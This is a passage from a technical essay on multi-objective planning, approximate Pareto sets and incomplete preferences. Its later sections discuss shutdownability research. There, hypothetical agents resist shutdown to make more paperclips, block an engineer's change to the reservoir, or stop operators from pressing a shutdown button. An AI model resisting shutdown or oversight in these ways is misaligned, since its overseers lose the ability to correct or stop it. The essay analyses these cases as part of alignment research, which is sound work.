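| 0.001 | 1,923 | 252.6 | 6 | – |
| 0.01 | 238 | 252.6 | 8 | – |
| 0.02 | 143 | 252.6 | 10 | 491 |
| 0.05 | 58 | 252.7 | 10 | 208 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 253.0 | 10 | 108 |

*Hypervolume* measures the size of the region that a set of value vectors dominates, bounded below by a chosen reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. In the reservoir, the four undominated vectors dominate an area of 6.12 above (0, 0), and removing the two in the middle reduces it to 5. For the submarine, the reference point is 25 moves and no treasure. At a precision of 0.02, 143 vectors dominate the same area, to one decimal place, as the 34,243 vectors in the exact set.

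At the two coarsest precisions, the hypervolume is larger than the exact one. No set of attainable vectors can have a larger hypervolume than the true undominated set, so some of the reported vectors must be unattainable. If the planner always rounded down, it would never overstate what a policy achieves. A hypervolume equal to the exact one doesn't prove that every vector is accurate, since errors that raise it can cancel errors that lower it.

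After $n$ rounds, a reported value is off by at most $n\delta/2$, because each rounding moves an entry by at most $\delta/2$ and backups average existing errors without enlarging them. The submarine makes at most 19 moves, so with $\delta = 0.02$, the error is at most 0.19.

The error can be serious over long horizons. Suppose a policy earns 0.004 at each of a thousand steps and the precision is 0.01. Every backup rounds 0.004 down to zero, so the planner computes a total of 0 instead of 4. With 0.006 per step, it computes 10 instead of 6. To guarantee a fixed accuracy, the planner has to make $\delta$ inversely proportional to the horizon. With two objectives, the limit on the size of each set then grows with the square of the horizon, which is still far slower than doubling at every step.

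The method did much worse on a second test, the *N-pyramid*, an N × N grid where the agent starts in a corner and the run ends when it reaches the opposite diagonal. Each step gives a reward of −1 in both objectives until the agent reaches a final cell $(x,y)$, where the reward is $(10x,10y)$. The agent moves in its chosen direction 95% of the time and in a random available direction otherwise. Within twelve hours, the planner solved N = 3 at every precision down to 0.005, but N = 4 only at 0.1 and 1.0. It solved N = 5 only at 1.0, where it reported 19 vectors.

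At N = 4 and a precision of 0.1, the starting cell's set had only 74 vectors. But an action in the middle of the grid can lead to four different cells, and four sets of 74 vectors have about 30 million combinations. The planner forms all of them before rounding. Adding the cells one at a time and rounding after each would avoid most of this work but introduce more rounding errors.

### What model checkers do

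Engineers check the reliability of communication protocols, schedulers and robots with programs called *probabilistic model checkers*, such as PRISM and Storm. These programs routinely approximate undominated sets for randomised policies. Early versions used linear programming, which limited the size of the systems they could handle. In *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012) replaced linear programming with successively better approximations and reported large gains in efficiency.

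The worked backup with five undominated vectors shows how such approximations can improve as the planner solves more single-reward problems. Planning for each objective alone gives (3, 0.5) and (0.5, 3). Planning for their sum gives (2, 2), which also proves that no policy has a sum above 4. So for any undiscovered vector, some lottery over these three policies falls short by at most 0.2 on each objective. A user who accepts that error can stop after these three problems. Solving two more, with weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), proves that the error is zero.

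For deterministic policies, Storm needs much more time. Delgrange and colleagues approximated the undominated sets of stationary policies to within 1% or 0.1% of each objective's range. These are some of their results:

| Problem | Objectives | States | Within 1% | Within 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 2 | 40,000 | 47 points, 258 seconds | 472 points, 3,105 seconds |
| Drone | 2 | 200,000 | 39 points, 400 seconds | 332 points, 5,799 seconds |
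| Larger drone problem | 2 | 400,000 | 36 points, 3,546 seconds | timed out |
| Job scheduling | 3 | 117 | 76 points, 2,042 seconds | timed out |
| Mutual exclusion protocol | 3 | 1,795 | timed out | timed out |

On the rover problem with two objectives, increasing the precision tenfold produced about ten times as many points. With three objectives, Storm failed on a problem with fewer than 2,000 states, though a problem's difficulty also depends on its structure.

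Some systems have too many states to store. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) handles these by simulating randomly chosen policies. Each policy is stored as a 32-bit number, which a hash function combines with the current state to pick an action. A policy therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, without a stored table of choices. Memory use stays constant however many states there are, and the program found useful approximations for problems that were too large for Storm. But it can't rule out that a much better policy exists among those it never sampled.

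Graphics processors (GPUs) can help with models that do fit in memory. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) reports that the GPU-based model checker MOPMC outperformed Storm and PRISM on larger models. The paper also notes that researchers have tested larger models much more thoroughly than larger numbers of objectives.

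### The cost of ignoring small differences

An approximate planner can omit the improvements that reveal a preferential gap. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the turbine-only policy A, at (3, 1), covers its improved version A+, at (3.1, 1.1). The list may therefore contain A but not A+, so the agent may choose A even though A+ is available and better on both objectives. The gap between A and the canal-only policy B remains because neither covers the other.

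Whether a difference counts as small also depends on where each scale has its zero. Adding 100 to every policy's electricity total leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but it turns totals of 1 and 3 into 101 and 103, which are within 2% of each other. A fixed tolerance in units of reward, like the one Mandow and colleagues use, avoids this problem, but its effect depends on the choice of units.

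The loss from choosing a listed policy can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small. Suppose the attainable vectors are (1, 10), (10, 9.5) and (10, 10), and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The first two form an approximate set, because (10, 9.5) covers (10, 10). Neither dominates the other, so the agent may pick (1, 10), which is nine units worse than (10, 10) on the first objective and no better on the second. The definition guarantees that every policy has a good substitute on the list, but not that every policy on the list is nearly undominated. Rounding can cause the same kind of loss when a small error on one objective makes a policy that is much worse on another appear undominated.

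If no other policy on the list covers the chosen one, any policy that dominates it is at most a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ better on each objective. In the example, (10, 9.5) meets this condition and (1, 10) does not.

An agent that may randomise can remove the loss. After choosing a policy from the list, it solves one more linear programme, which maximises the sum of the objectives while keeping each at least as high as under the chosen policy. The resulting policy must be undominated, since any policy that dominated it would also meet these requirements and have a higher sum. Without randomisation, this step can be difficult. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis note that even for routes through a network with two objectives, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given value vector is undominated.

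Small losses can also add up if the agent replans. If each new plan is 1% worse on every objective than the one before, the agent will have lost about half the value on each objective after 70 switches. An agent that keeps its first plan incurs the approximation error only once.

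## Finding one undominated policy by weighting the objectives

An agent that needs only one undominated policy can find it without computing an exact or approximate list of them all. It picks a strictly positive weight for each objective, replaces every reward vector with its weighted sum, and solves the resulting single-reward Markov decision process. The best policy for the weighted reward is undominated in the original problem.

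In the reservoir example, with weights of 0.6 for electricity and 0.4 for irrigation, a turbine release, worth (2.4, 0.8), has a weighted sum of 1.44 + 0.32 = 1.76. A canal release has a weighted sum of 1.44. Value iteration therefore selects the turbine release both times, which gives policy A, with value (3, 1).

The proof takes two lines. Expected totals are linear, so a policy's value in the weighted problem is $\sum_i w_iV_i^{\pi}$. If some policy $\pi'$ dominated the best policy $\pi$, then

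$$\sum_i w_i\big(V_i^{\pi'}-V_i^{\pi}\big)>0,$$

because no term is negative and at least one is positive, so $\pi$ would not be the best after all.

The proof doesn't depend on which policies the agent may choose from, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) states the result for any class of policies. With a single reward, memory and lotteries never improve on the best deterministic Markov policy, so the policy that value iteration finds is undominated even among policies that use them.

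An agent that keeps its weights constant also doesn't need to commit to a policy in advance. It can work out each choice on arrival and still follow an undominated policy, as with equal weights in the coin-flip example with X and Y. It can break ties however it likes, because any combination of tied actions is still optimal for the weighted reward. In the reservoir, equal weights make both kinds of release worth 1.6, and the four ways of combining them are the four undominated policies. But if the agent changes its weights along the way, it can end up with a dominated policy. In the coin-flip example, this happens if it puts more than 10/11 of the weight on the second objective at X and more than 10/11 on the first at Y, because it then takes the small prize in both places.

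### Zero weights and near misses

The weights must all be positive to guarantee an undominated policy. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example with five options, including two worth (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). If the second objective has zero weight, these two tie for best, and the planner may return (0.8, 0.2) even though (0.8, 0.7) dominates it. An option like (0.8, 0.2) is *weakly Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no alternative is better on every objective. Planning for electricity alone was sure to find an undominated policy in the reservoir example only because no other policy produced as much electricity.

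An agent that wants to put electricity first can keep only the policies that tie for the most electricity, then maximise a sum of the objectives with positive weights among those. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the attainable vectors form a closed convex set, a vector is undominated exactly when it survives some finite series of weighted maximisations, the last of which gives every objective positive weight.

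When the planner's answer is only approximate, it can be much worse than a dominating policy on an objective with a very small weight. If a policy's weighted sum is $\eta$ below the maximum, a policy that dominates it can be better on objective $i$ by at most $\eta/w_i$. With a shortfall of 0.01 and equal weights of 1/2, this bound is 0.02 on either objective, but for an objective with a weight of 0.001 it is 10.

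For discounted problems without a last step, Grand-Clément bounds $\eta$. If value iteration stops when its estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the true values, the policy it suggests falls short by at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.018 at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$. Stopping early is therefore much safer here than in White's recursion, which could keep a badly dominated policy on its list however long it ran. In that example, value iteration with equal weights rejects the bad policy after one step, by a margin of 0.5 to 0.75.

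Changing the units of a reward may change which policy the agent finds, but the policy will still be undominated. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* warns that a reward on a much larger scale can outweigh the others in the sum even when its weight is small. This is a problem for a user who wants a particular trade-off, but not for an agent that will accept any undominated policy.

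### The cost of one policy

Forming the weighted rewards takes one multiplication per objective for each state and action. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 3 objectives, that is 30,000 multiplications, done once whatever the horizon. Value iteration then takes about ten million operations for each decision in the horizon, the same as for an agent with complete preferences.

The number of undominated policies doesn't affect how much computation this takes. In the chain with a discount factor of 1/2, a hundred decisions give $2^{100}$ undominated vectors, but an agent with fixed weights only has to compare two numbers at each step. The submarine problem, which the exact recursion could not solve at seven columns, is also easy for such an agent. Weighting doesn't help if a world has too many states for ordinary planning, but an agent with a single reward has the same problem.

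### Aumann's observation and Evren's theorem

The idea behind this method appears in the earliest work on incomplete preferences. Aumann noted in 1962 that if a function respects every strict preference, as a positively weighted sum does, then any option that maximises it is maximal, meaning that the agent strictly prefers no available alternative. This holds for the same reason as in the two-line proof. Evren adds that the function only has to respect strict preferences, so the result still holds if it ranks options that the agent considers equal.

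It is harder to determine whether every maximal option can be reached in this way. Evren credits Aumann with showing that it can when the menu is polyhedral (has flat faces). Aumann corrected one of the original theorems in 1964, but that theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference, as the objectives do here.

Evren's own theorem covers any convex menu, flat-faced or not. It applies to an agent that prefers $p$ to $q$ exactly when every function in a set $U$ gives $p$ a strictly higher average. If $U$ is convex and compact (for a range of weights, this means that it includes its endpoints), then the maximal options in a convex menu $K$ are

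$$M(K)=\bigcup_{u\in U}\ \arg\max_{q\in K}\ \mathbb{E}_q[u].$$

Maximising each function in turn therefore recovers all the maximal options and nothing else.

This can fail under the representation of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in which a strict preference for $p$ requires only that no function gives $p$ a lower value than the alternative and at least one gives it a higher value. Pareto dominance has this form, and its set of functions includes electricity alone. Maximising electricity alone can return a dominated option, as in the example with the zero weight. Keeping only the weights strictly between 0 and 1 removes the functions that ignore an objective, but then some maximal options, like the point (1, 0) on the round disc, may maximise none of the remaining functions. Evren proves that no choice of functions avoids both problems unless the agent ranks every pair of options or has no strict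 preferences.

This difficulty does not arise in finite planning problems if the agent may randomise. The policies' value vectors then form a polytope, so by Isermann's theorem every undominated policy is optimal for some strictly positive weights.

Under Evren's representation, the agent ignores some improvements. If $U$ contains electricity, irrigation and their mixtures, the agent does not prefer (0.8, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.2), because both score 0.8 on electricity alone. Evren considers this acceptable because the representation makes the maximal options easy to compute. The problem nearly disappears if the weights must lie between 1/4 and 3/4, as in the reply to the cake objection. The agent then prefers (0.8, 0.7), which scores higher at every permitted weight. It still does not rank a few borderline pairs, such as (3, 0) and (0, 1), which tie at 0.75 when $w=1/4$.

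### What weighting misses

If the agent isn't allowed to randomise, weighting can't reach the unsupported policies. Somebody might well want one of these in Space Traders, flying out directly and back indirectly, which was best under the 88% rule (90% chance of success in 14.5 units of time). Whatever the weights, it scores lower than either teleporting out and returning indirectly (85% in 8.5) or flying indirectly both ways (100% in 22).

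Going from 85% to 90% takes 1.2 more units of time per percentage point, while going from 90% to 100% takes only 0.75. An agent whose weights justify the first step will therefore also take the second, so it won't stop at 90% under any weights. A lottery that teleports out with probability 0.6 and otherwise flies indirectly both ways would do better, with a 91% chance in 13.9 units.

The 88% rule suggests one way to reach such policies, which is to set a minimum for every objective except one and maximise the remaining one. This method can select any undominated policy if the minimums are that policy's own totals, because a policy that met them and did better on the remaining objective would dominate it. Several policies may tie, so the planner again needs a second round.

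With lotteries, this can be solved with one linear programme that has an extra inequality for each minimum. Without lotteries, it is NP-hard, as is hitting exact targets. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an approximation scheme for deterministic policies that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\varepsilon$. Whether such a scheme existed had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

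Another way is to measure how far each policy falls short of an *ideal point*, which combines the best attainable total on each objective. The *Chebyshev* method picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_i\ \lambda_i\big(V_i^{*}-V_i^{\pi}\big),$$

where $V_i^*$ is the best total for objective $i$ alone and the $\lambda_i$ are positive. In the worked backup, the ideal point is (3, 3). With $\lambda=(0.8,\,0.2)$, the method finds the unsupported vector (2.5, 1):

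| Value vector | Shortfalls | Weighted shortfalls | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5) | 0 and 2.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2.5, 1) | 0.5 and 2 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (2, 2) | 1 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 2.5) | 2 and 0.5 | 1.6 and 0.1 | 1.6 |
| (0.5, 3) | 2.5 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 |

To target a particular policy, one makes each $\lambda_i$ inversely proportional to that policy's shortfall on objective $i$. Its weighted shortfalls are then all equal, so another policy can score better only if it is better on every objective, and can tie only if it is at least as good on every objective. If the target is undominated, only policies with the same value vector tie with it. With other values of $\lambda$, a dominated policy may tie for the best score. Qiu and colleagues prove that the method can find every weakly Pareto-optimal policy and that a unique solution is undominated.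 Perny and Weng break ties by adding a small multiple of the total shortfall to the score.

The Chebyshev method is useful even when lotteries are available. In the reservoir, a weighted sum with unequal weights always selects A or B, and equal weights leave A, B and everything between them tied, so no weights single out (2, 2). The Chebyshev method selects (2, 2) when both $\lambda$'s are equal. Perny and Weng compared the two methods in simulations of a robot that moves around a grid and collects two conflicting rewards. The weighted sum usually gave lopsided totals, whereas the Chebyshev policies were always balanced, even when they designed the first move so that every deterministic policy was lopsided.

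However, ordinary value iteration no longer works, because the largest shortfall of a whole plan isn't a sum of rewards from its steps. The best policy may also depend on the starting state. If lotteries are allowed, Perny and Weng's method solves one ordinary problem per objective to find the ideal point, then solves one linear programme. When the rewards and transitions are unknown, Qiu and colleagues' method can learn a solution to accuracy $\varepsilon$ from a number of practice runs roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. They left an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies as an open question.

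The puzzle about adding numbers also shows why finding the best deterministic policy is hard here. Its two objectives are the probabilities of reaching two goals, so the ideal point is (1, 1). If both $\lambda$'s are 1, a deterministic policy can score 1/2 only by dividing the numbers into two equal sums. The numbers 2, 3 and 7 can't be divided that way, so the best score is 7/12. A planner that could always find the best score quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

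Joshi, Lauffer and Seshia adapt value iteration to this task in *Deterministic Pareto-Optimal Policy Synthesis for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their version of Bellman's equation, modelled on the Chebyshev method, takes the preference between objectives as an extra input. They prove that its estimates never fall below the true Pareto front and converge steadily to a set that covers it. From these estimates, they can extract an approximately Pareto-optimal deterministic policy for any preference. In their experiments, the algorithm recovered complex trade-offs. But convergence alone doesn't limit the number of rounds. The puzzle also implies that, unless P = NP, no method can always find the exact best policy in polynomial time.

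### When beliefs differ as well as goals

All of these methods assume that every objective uses the same transition probabilities, but an agent might also be undecided about what the world is like. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies a machine that acts for two people with different goals and different beliefs. The same mathematics applies to one agent with two outlooks, each a belief paired with a goal, if the agent prefers one plan to another only when the first Pareto-dominates the second in expected utility across the outlooks.

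In Critch's example, a robot can give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or split it between them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Before the robot decides, its camera will show the cake with a red or a green tint. Alice is 90% sure the tint will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

| Robot's policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
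| Red: all to Alice. Green: all to Bob | 27 | 27 |

Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises the weighted sum of the two utilities, with weights of 1/2. Splitting scores 20 and giving the whole cake to either person scores 15, so the robot splits the cake whatever its colour, which is a dominated policy.

The two-line proof still works if the robot chooses a whole policy at the start, when the second policy has a weighted sum of 27 and splitting has 20. The mistake is to use the same weights again after seeing the colour. Critch proves that the weight on each outlook has to be multiplied by the probability that its belief gave to the observations so far. With $o$ for the observations and $a$ for the actions up to now, the next action must maximise

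$$\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o\mid a)\;\mathbb{E}_j\big[U_j\mid o,\,a,\,\text{next action}\big].$$

After a red tint, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. After a green tint, the weights are swapped and giving Bob the whole cake scores highest. The robot therefore acts as if Alice and Bob had bet the cake on the colour.

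The rule comes from an imaginary problem in which a hidden coin flip decides at the start which outlook is correct, with probabilities equal to the initial weights. A policy's expected utility in this problem is the weighted sum, and the new weights are what the robot would get by updating its beliefs about the coin. If the two outlooks share a belief, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so constant weights are enough. If they differ only in belief, the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating, with the initial weights as the prior.

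Shifting weight from one goal to another makes sense only if each goal is tied to a particular belief, as it is with two people. But a single agent might think that either goal could go with either belief, which makes four objectives instead of two. The policy that depends on the colour then scores 27 on two of them and 3 on the other two, while splitting scores 20 on all four. Splitting is now undominated, and it is the best policy if all four objectives have equal weight.

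An example from Grand-Clément shows that an agent with two outlooks may also need memory. In a version with buttons, the agent presses one of two buttons at each step until one works. Under the first outlook, only the first button works, and success is worth 1. Under the second, only the second button works, and success is worth 4. Each step of delay halves the value. An agent that returns to equal weights at every step tries the second button first because its prize is larger. If that fails, the state is unchanged, so the agent keeps pressing the second button forever. This policy is worth (0, 4) under the two outlooks, but trying the second button once and then switching to the first is worth (1/2, 4). Under Critch's rule, the failure reduces the weight on the second outlook to zero, so the agent switches.

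With different beliefs, finding the best policy for given weights is no longer an ordinary planning problem. Grand-Clément notes that it is NP-hard even for two models with equal weights and a finite horizon. But an agent with complete preferences and one goal faces the same problem if it thinks two models of the world are equally likely, so the difficulty comes from uncertainty about the world, and preferential gaps don't add to it.

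An agent with gaps doesn't have to use any particular weights, so it has an easier option. It can plan for one outlook first and use the other only to break ties and to choose what to do after events that the first outlook's belief rules out. The second step is also an ordinary planning problem, with at most twice as many states because the agent has to remember whether such an event has happened. The resulting policy is undominated but can be very one-sided. For example, if the robot puts Alice's outlook first, she gets the whole cake whatever the colour.

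## Whether an agent committed to one policy still has incomplete preferences

An agent that plans with fixed weights does exactly what an agent with complete preferences would do, so its own preferences may seem to have become complete. By Isermann's theorem, if the agent may randomise, every undominated policy maximises a weighted sum of the objectives for some strictly positive weights. An agent following such a policy therefore acts, throughout that problem, as if it were maximising that sum, and an agent that maximises a weighted sum ranks every pair of policies. If acting this way is enough to make an agent's preferences complete, the agent can plan with little computation only by giving up its preferential gaps.

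This conclusion holds even without lotteries. In the worked backup, the vector (2.5, 1) is unsupported, so no weighted sum of the objectives ranks it first. The Chebyshev score does rank it first, and it also ranks every pair of vectors.

The weak point is the inference from how the agent acts in one problem to what it prefers. In the reservoir problem, the turbine-only policy A is best for any weight on electricity from 1/2 to 1. An agent with no weights would also follow A if A was the first undominated policy it found. Preferences also cover options the agent doesn't have in this problem, so we need to know how it would choose among those, and in particular whether it would use the same weights again.

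Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. On this definition, an agent that uses the same weights and the same tie-breaking rule in every problem has complete preferences, even if its designers intended them to be incomplete. An agent that picks new weights for each problem may still have incomplete preferences.

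### A contract between two pizza eaters

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents have a reason to get rid of the gaps in their preferences. In their example, John and David share a pizza and can trade it for one with a different topping, but either can veto a trade. Three of the toppings are enough to show the problem.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
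| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they may never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each gives up a veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

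To see what kind of thing this contract is, suppose they start with mushroom with probability 1/4 and anchovy with probability 3/4. They then get one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy.

| Trade mushroom for anchovy | Trade anchovy for pepperoni | Average utility (John, David) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | (1.25, 2.5) |
| Always | Never | (1, 3) |
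| Never | Always | (2.75, 1.75) |
| Always | Always | (2.5, 2.25) |
| Always | With probability 1/3 | (1.5, 2.75) |

The vetoes produce the top row. None of the other three deterministic policies dominates it, and always accepting both trades would make David worse off. The bottom row does dominate it, because they still have anchovy three-quarters of the time but have pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time.

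The contract is therefore a randomised policy. It is best when John's utility has a weight of 1/3 and David's has a weight of 2/3. Those weights give a complete ranking of the three toppings, with anchovy and pepperoni tied above mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable whenever some option is unranked against two others, one of which is better than the other. They argue that such a system can always gain by completing its preferences, possibly at random. But the gain in the pizza example is relative to the veto rule, under which John and David consider each trade separately. A Pareto planner compares whole policies, including the chance of each offer, so it would already have rejected the top row. Once it has an undominated policy, no contract can improve on that policy for both parties.

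*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that its traders are oddly inconsistent, since they ignore the future when they trade but not when they sign the contract. It suggests that this could still describe a system whose preferences a designer or evolution has shaped in advance. It also notes that the value of holding a mushroom pizza may change as time runs out or as the traders learn what other people will offer for it. The traders may then have to commit to a policy instead of a fixed ranking, as a planner for a multi-objective Markov decision process does from the start.

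### What the agent may do and what it does

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choices the agent makes. At the start of the reservoir problem, the agent's preferences permit four policies and require none of them. If the agent picks A, we can predict the rest of its behaviour, but its preferences also permitted B. Petersen compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it prefers hay to water.

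Petersen defines trammelling as the shrinking of the set of permitted options through repeated choice. On this definition, following a plan doesn't trammel the agent, because its other options were permitted when it picked the plan. Petersen argues that this holds whether or not the problem involves chance, as long as the agent knows the problem's structure. This argument is conceptual, whereas the theorems about trammelling cover agents that are *unaware* of some of their future choices. Such an agent reaches what looked like the end of the problem and finds another decision, to which it had given no probability.

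The unexpected decisions cause no trammelling if they lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about, but they can cause some if they lead to new outcomes. For example, suppose the agent thinks it is choosing between A+, at (3.1, 1.1), and B, at (1, 3). It takes B and then discovers that it can swap B for A, at (3, 1). Petersen extends dynamic strong maximality to such cases by ruling out any outcome worse than one the agent knew it could have had. The agent gave up A+, which is better than A, so it must keep B even though A and B are unranked.

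Two results limit this effect when preferences are transitive. First, if the available outcomes are unranked against each other and no outcome that could ever arise is better than any of them, the agent remains free to choose any of them. Second, if outcomes fall into classes, and the agent ranks every pair within a class but no pair from different classes, it always remains free to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. For example, if the agent ranks outcomes by number of coins, but only when they share a shutdown time, and there are three possible shutdown times, it can still choose among at least three outcomes, the one with the most coins for each time.

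All these theorems assume there are no chance events, though Petersen expects the main conclusions to hold when there are. The result about classes doesn't apply to Pareto dominance, so only the more general results are available for a Pareto agent. A and B are both better than (0, 0), so they would have to be in the same class as (0, 0), but they are unranked against each other.

### What happens after the start

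Wentworth was not satisfied by this reply, and argued in the discussion of Petersen's article that it "frontloads all the trammelling" by moving it to the moment when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent acts as if its preferences were complete, and it doesn't help that nobody knew beforehand which complete preferences it would act on. An agent with a preferential gap between having its shutdown button pressed and not pressed might pick a plan that ensures nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from interfering with that plan.

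Petersen agreed that permitting several plans at the start isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal adds other requirements for this reason. He and Wentworth then discussed whether an agent's behaviour would reveal a gap in its preferences. Wentworth wanted an agent that never spends resources to cause or prevent the button being pressed, but does spend them to get better results whether or not it is pressed. He accepted that such behaviour would reveal a gap, but the exchange didn't settle his question of whether a capable agent using Petersen's rule could keep behaving this way.

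Pareto planning alone doesn't guarantee this behaviour. Suppose the reservoir is full at the last decision, and an engineer is about to divert the water from the turbines to the canal. The agent can prevent this by giving up 0.1 units of each good. Blocking the engineer yields (2.3, 0.7) and allowing the change yields (0.8, 2.4). Neither dominates the other, so a Pareto agent may do either. If it weights the goods 0.6 and 0.4, blocking scores 1.66 and allowing the change scores 1.44, so it will block the engineer. Wentworth's worry is therefore justified for this agent.

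Thornley adds a principle against accepting a loss to shift probability between outcomes that the agent doesn't rank. In one example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips could be shut down after one step or after two. If it resists shutdown, it makes one fewer paperclip in either case, but is much more likely to run for two steps.

| Option | Chance of the longer run | Paperclips if the run is short | Paperclips if the run is long | Average |
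|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 90% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. But we can treat the two run lengths as separate objectives, each measured by the number of paperclips the agent makes if its run has that length. Allowing shutdown is then worth (1, 3) and resisting is worth (0, 2), so allowing shutdown dominates, and any agent with fixed positive weights on the two lengths will choose it.

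Thornley describes the preferences of such agents as "complete in deployment". They have gaps between runs of different lengths, but in practice the agents always choose between gambles that give every length some chance, and they can rank those. So completing the preferences with fixed weights doesn't necessarily bring back the behaviour that the gaps were meant to prevent. The weights must not depend on how likely the agent makes each length. The argument also depends on resistance making outcomes worse. If resisting made the longer run better, (1, 3) might become unranked against a pair such as (0, 4), and some weights would favour resisting.

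### Two menus

An observer must see choices from more than one menu of options to tell an agent with gaps in its preferences from an agent with complete preferences. Petersen suggests comparing the menus {A, A+, B} and {A+, B, B+}. Let B+ be (1.1, 3.1), and suppose the observer can offer each menu many times, in separate problems.

| Agent | Chooses from {A, A+, B} | Chooses from {A+, B, B+} |
|---|---|---|
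| Pareto agent that picks at random | A+ or B | A+ or B+ |
| Agent indifferent between A+ and B | A+ or B | B+ |
| Agent with equal weights | A+ | A+ or B+ |

No single utility function fits the top row. If an agent maximises a utility function and takes sometimes A+ and sometimes B from the first menu, it must give them the same utility. If it takes B+ but never B from the second menu, B+ must have a higher utility than B, and therefore than A+. It would then never take A+ from the second menu.

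The test has to be repeated because an agent that picks A+ from the first menu and B+ from the second might weight the objectives equally, or might have gaps in its preferences and have happened to choose that way. Even then, a Pareto agent that always resolves a gap in the same direction may never reveal it.

*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) develops a formal version of this test. In one example, a version of the small-improvement test, a person chooses x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always chooses y over z. Ok and Tserenjigmid say that a lack of strict preference explains a person's random choices if the person sometimes picks each of the options that nothing else on the menu beats, and never picks any other option.

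They warn that passing such a test doesn't prove the explanation. Someone who picks x over y 99% of the time might be breaking ties in a lopsided way, but more plausibly prefers x and sometimes makes a mistake. Similarly, the top row of the table might come from an agent with complete preferences that keep changing. We can find out which it is by inspecting a planner's program, but we can't do that with a person.

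Economists disagree about how well choices can distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to tell a person who is indifferent from one who can't decide. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, holds that sequences of trades can reveal the difference but one-shot choices can't. An agent that trades only between options it is indifferent between never ends up with something worse than it started with, but an agent that trades between unranked options can. Mandler (2025) gives an equivalent definition, on which an agent is indifferent between two options if exactly the same options are better than each of them and exactly the same options are worse. A and B fail this condition because A+ is better than A but not better than B. However, a competent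 agent with incomplete preferences avoids sequences of trades that would leave it worse off, so an observer may never see the losses that Mandler's test relies on.

### When the choices add up

The two menus reveal gaps only if they belong to separate problems. Suppose instead that the agent faces one after the other and its rewards are added together. If it takes B from the first menu and A+ from the second, it gets (1, 3) + (3.1, 1.1) = (4.1, 4.1). Taking A+ first and then B+ would give (4.2, 4.2), so its choices form a dominated plan.

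Choosing at random doesn't help. If the agent has some chance of taking B from the first menu and some chance of taking A+ from the second, it can shift a little probability from B to A+ in the first and the same amount from A+ to B+ in the second. Overall, this replaces some chance of B with an equal chance of B+, which improves both totals. The pattern that no utility function fits is therefore always dominated if both menus are part of one problem with additive rewards. Isermann's theorem implies this too, since any undominated policy for the combined problem is best for some weights, and a utility function with those weights fits its choices from both menus.

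Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right about agents that rank plans by expected totals, when everything the agent will ever do counts towards the same totals. If such an agent plans competently, it will act throughout as if it had one set of weights, so its behaviour won't reveal the gaps in its preferences. Those gaps affect only which plan it picks at the start and what it would have done in a different problem.

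Many agents face more than one such problem. Suppose that two districts each run a copy of the same reservoir program, and nobody adds up the results. One copy may favour electricity and the other irrigation, and neither district could improve its plan for both purposes. If a regional authority adds the results together, the pair of plans may be dominated by another pair. Whether an agent can safely let the gaps in its preferences show in its choices therefore depends on which results are added together.

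### What the agent has to remember

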